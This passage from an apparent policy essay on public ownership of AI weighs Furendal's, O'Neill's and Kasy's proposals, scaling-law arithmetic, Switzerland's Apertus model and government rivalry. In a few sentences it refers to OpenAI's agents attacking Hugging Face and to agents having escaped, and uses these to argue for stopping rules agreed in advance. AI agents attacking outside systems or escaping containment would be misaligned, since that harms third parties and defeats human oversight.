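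Furendal considers several reasons for collective ownership. One is that training data may be a common resource that developers have enclosed, in which case the public may deserve compensation. A sceptic could reply that developers own the models they train, but the data remain available to anyone else who wants to train one. Furendal answers that the supply may not last. Developers have already used most of the good human writing online, machine-written text is diluting what remains, and news organisations may lose the income that pays for more. This explains why early developers had an advantage, but it doesn't show that the public should run their companies. Furendal himself accepts that a basic income or a similar payment might be enough.

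Furendal finds the argument from political power more convincing. A company that dominates an essential technology can lobby against laws or threaten to move its investment to another country. Redistributing its profits would not remove that power, and the company might use it to defeat regulation, so he thinks the public may need a say inside the company. But a company strong enough to defeat a safety law could probably also defeat a law transferring its shares, so his argument is strongest as a reason to act early.

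In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) take a similar argument further. They use "alignment problem" to mean more than the technical difficulty of making AI systems follow human intentions. They argue that developers who compete for profit in an economy devoted to growth will build systems that serve profit and growth. They suggest converting the main AI laboratories into non-profits with a social purpose and collective ownership, and cite research indicating that democratic and non-profit businesses are more likely to meet people's real needs.

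OpenAI's history shows the risk of changing ownership one company at a time. A non-profit already controlled OpenAI in 2023, yet the board could not keep Altman out once the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. A worker cooperative might have been even less likely to stop him, since nearly all of the staff sided with him. Converting every American laboratory at once would leave staff and customers with no unconverted domestic rival to move to.

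O'Neill and colleagues also note that AI affects everyone, not just a laboratory's employees, and see a strong case for nationalising AI development or moving it to an international institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They would limit the harm from growth with measures such as caps on data centres' energy use. Such a cap could stop a run that would exceed it, without anyone having to judge the model.

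Switzerland has produced a model publicly without taking over any company. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus with its weights, training code and documentation of its data. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. By the approximation used earlier, its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in China's draft rules.

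The three institutions could have stopped training Apertus without consulting shareholders or worrying about customers, but they have no authority over anyone else's training runs and can't recall the weights they published. Researchers can fully inspect a public model like this, and users gain an alternative to private suppliers. It does little to restrain the most dangerous private models, and a public laboratory that reached the frontier and still published its weights would create a new risk.

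Cost is the main obstacle to a public frontier model. Furendal cites estimates that training Google's original Transformer model cost about $900 in 2017 and training Gemini Ultra cost around $190 million in 2023. Governments have paid for larger projects, such as the Apollo programme, so a rich country could afford a frontier model if its voters thought it was worth the money.

### The means of prediction

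The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy thinks the most important question about AI is who chooses what it tries to achieve. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, makes the argument in four steps:

1. An AI system takes in data and chooses actions that maximise a measurable objective. A social media feed, for example, may choose the posts that keep people scrolling the longest.
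2. Most controversies arise because people disagree about the objective, not because the system fails to achieve it. Software that accurately screens out job applicants who might join a union works well for the employer and badly for the applicants.
3. Whoever controls the inputs chooses the objective. Kasy calls these inputs the means of prediction, and the main ones are data, compute, expertise and energy.
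4. The people affected should therefore have a say in the objective, through democratic control of the inputs.

Giving each person property rights in their own data would not be enough. Kasy gives the example of a health insurer that wants to predict a disease. The insurer collects records using differential privacy, a technique that adds enough randomness to hide whether any particular person's record is in the data. Sharing a record then has almost no effect on the person who shares it, so people agree to share. The insurer learns which visible characteristics are associated with the disease and refuses to cover anyone who has them, including people who never shared a record. Everyone who shared a record consented, but no one person could have prevented this outcome by refusing.

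Kasy uses a production function to explain why so few companies control the inputs. It relates a model's performance to its size and to the amount of data. A well-known version, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated in 2022, is:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the loss is the average error in predicting the next token. The 1.69 is the part of the error that no model can remove, because language is never completely predictable. The term with N is the error from a model too simple to capture the patterns in the text. The term with D is the error from having too little text, which leads a model to mistake coincidences for patterns. Some examples show how quickly the gains shrink:

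| Weights | Tokens | Training operations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.91 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.80 |

Each row takes a hundred times as much compute as the row above it. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion weights reduces the loss by 0.22, but going from 100 billion to a trillion reduces it by only 0.11. Kasy concludes that good ideas about algorithms were not enough to dominate the industry, because a developer also had to buy compute and data on a scale that universities and other non-commercial laboratories could not match.

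Diminishing returns usually help small producers, and under this formula a developer with one hundredth of the compute ends up only slightly behind. The formula therefore implies concentration only if customers pay much more for a slightly better model, or if large developers can spread their costs over more users. Both seem to be true to some extent. A $1 billion training run costs $100 per user for a company with 10 million users, but $1 per user for a company with a billion.

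Kasy expects a shortage of data to limit further progress. Models have improved considerably since he wrote this in January 2026. One way round the shortage is to train models on mathematical and programming problems whose answers a program can check, much as earlier systems mastered chess and go by playing against themselves.

The cases of 2026 suggest that his claim about control of the inputs is too simple. SpaceX owns many of the chips that Claude runs on, but Anthropic decides what to train Claude to do. Authors supplied valuable data and received money but no influence over the model. The owner of one input may have a veto, but choosing the objective requires control of the organisation that combines the inputs.

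Kasy also thinks the debate pays too much attention to systems that fail to pursue the intended objective, when the main conflicts are between people. This plays down a major safety risk. Nobody at OpenAI chose its agents' attack on Hugging Face as an objective. Even a perfectly democratic choice of objective would not have prevented it, although a democratic body might have decided to move more slowly or spend more on containment.

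Kasy proposes two ways to give people a say in particular uses of AI, such as workplace automation or predictive policing, where it is fairly clear who is affected. Under sortition, a representative group chosen at random, as in jury service, meets regularly, hears evidence and decides. Under liquid democracy, everyone may vote on an issue or pass their vote to someone they trust, who may also pass it on.

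A frontier training run could affect everyone in the world. An assembly of randomly chosen people could still decide in advance which test results should stop a run, and leave an inspector to apply the rule. That would work better than convening the assembly after agents had escaped. But the assembly would need legal power over the developer or over an essential input, such as chips or electricity.

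### Rivalry between governments

A public owner would not have to win customers or satisfy shareholders, but it might still fear falling behind another country. The US government started the Manhattan Project, which Furendal mentions as an example of successful public research, for fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and continued it after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whom O'Neill and colleagues quote in support of nationalisation, wanted the US government to take charge largely to stay ahead of China.

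The earlier example of two developers applies to governments too. With a prize worth 10, a developer stops racing on its own if it puts the loss from a disaster above 50. A government has better reason than a company to put the loss that high, because it cares, or should care, about harm to its whole population. A company can't lose more than it owns. But a government may think the prize is larger, if winning means military superiority. With a prize worth 100, it would stop on its own only if it put the loss above 500.

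Governments face a different kind of pressure from the market dependence that Brenner described. A tenant could lose his farm for growing wheat too expensively, but a state does not lose its territory because its AI is second best for a year. Governments fear a future defeat, which is much harder to measure, and officials can exaggerate the danger to justify going faster.

China offers only indirect evidence about public ownership, because Moonshot and most other leading Chinese developers are private companies. But Kalash describes China's AI infrastructure as an industrial and geopolitical project of the state. The Chinese government has more direct power over its companies than the American government has, and it has proposed controls on exporting the largest models. Yet President Xi rejected Amodei's plan for a joint slowdown, as President Trump did, which suggests that a state able to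 slow its developers will not necessarily want to.

Public ownership could make an international agreement on limits easier to reach. If each government controlled its country's developers, two governments could agree on a limit without needing the consent of a dozen companies or a way around competition law. Each would still have to verify that the other was complying, and a state may be able to hide a training run better than a company with shareholders.

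An international laboratory like the one O'Neill and colleagues suggest would go further, because its member states would share one model and decide together whether to stop training it. It would also answer Furendal's objection that nationalising Silicon Valley might give Americans a say but would exclude most of the world. Its council could restrain the race only if both the United States and China joined and gave up their separate frontier projects.
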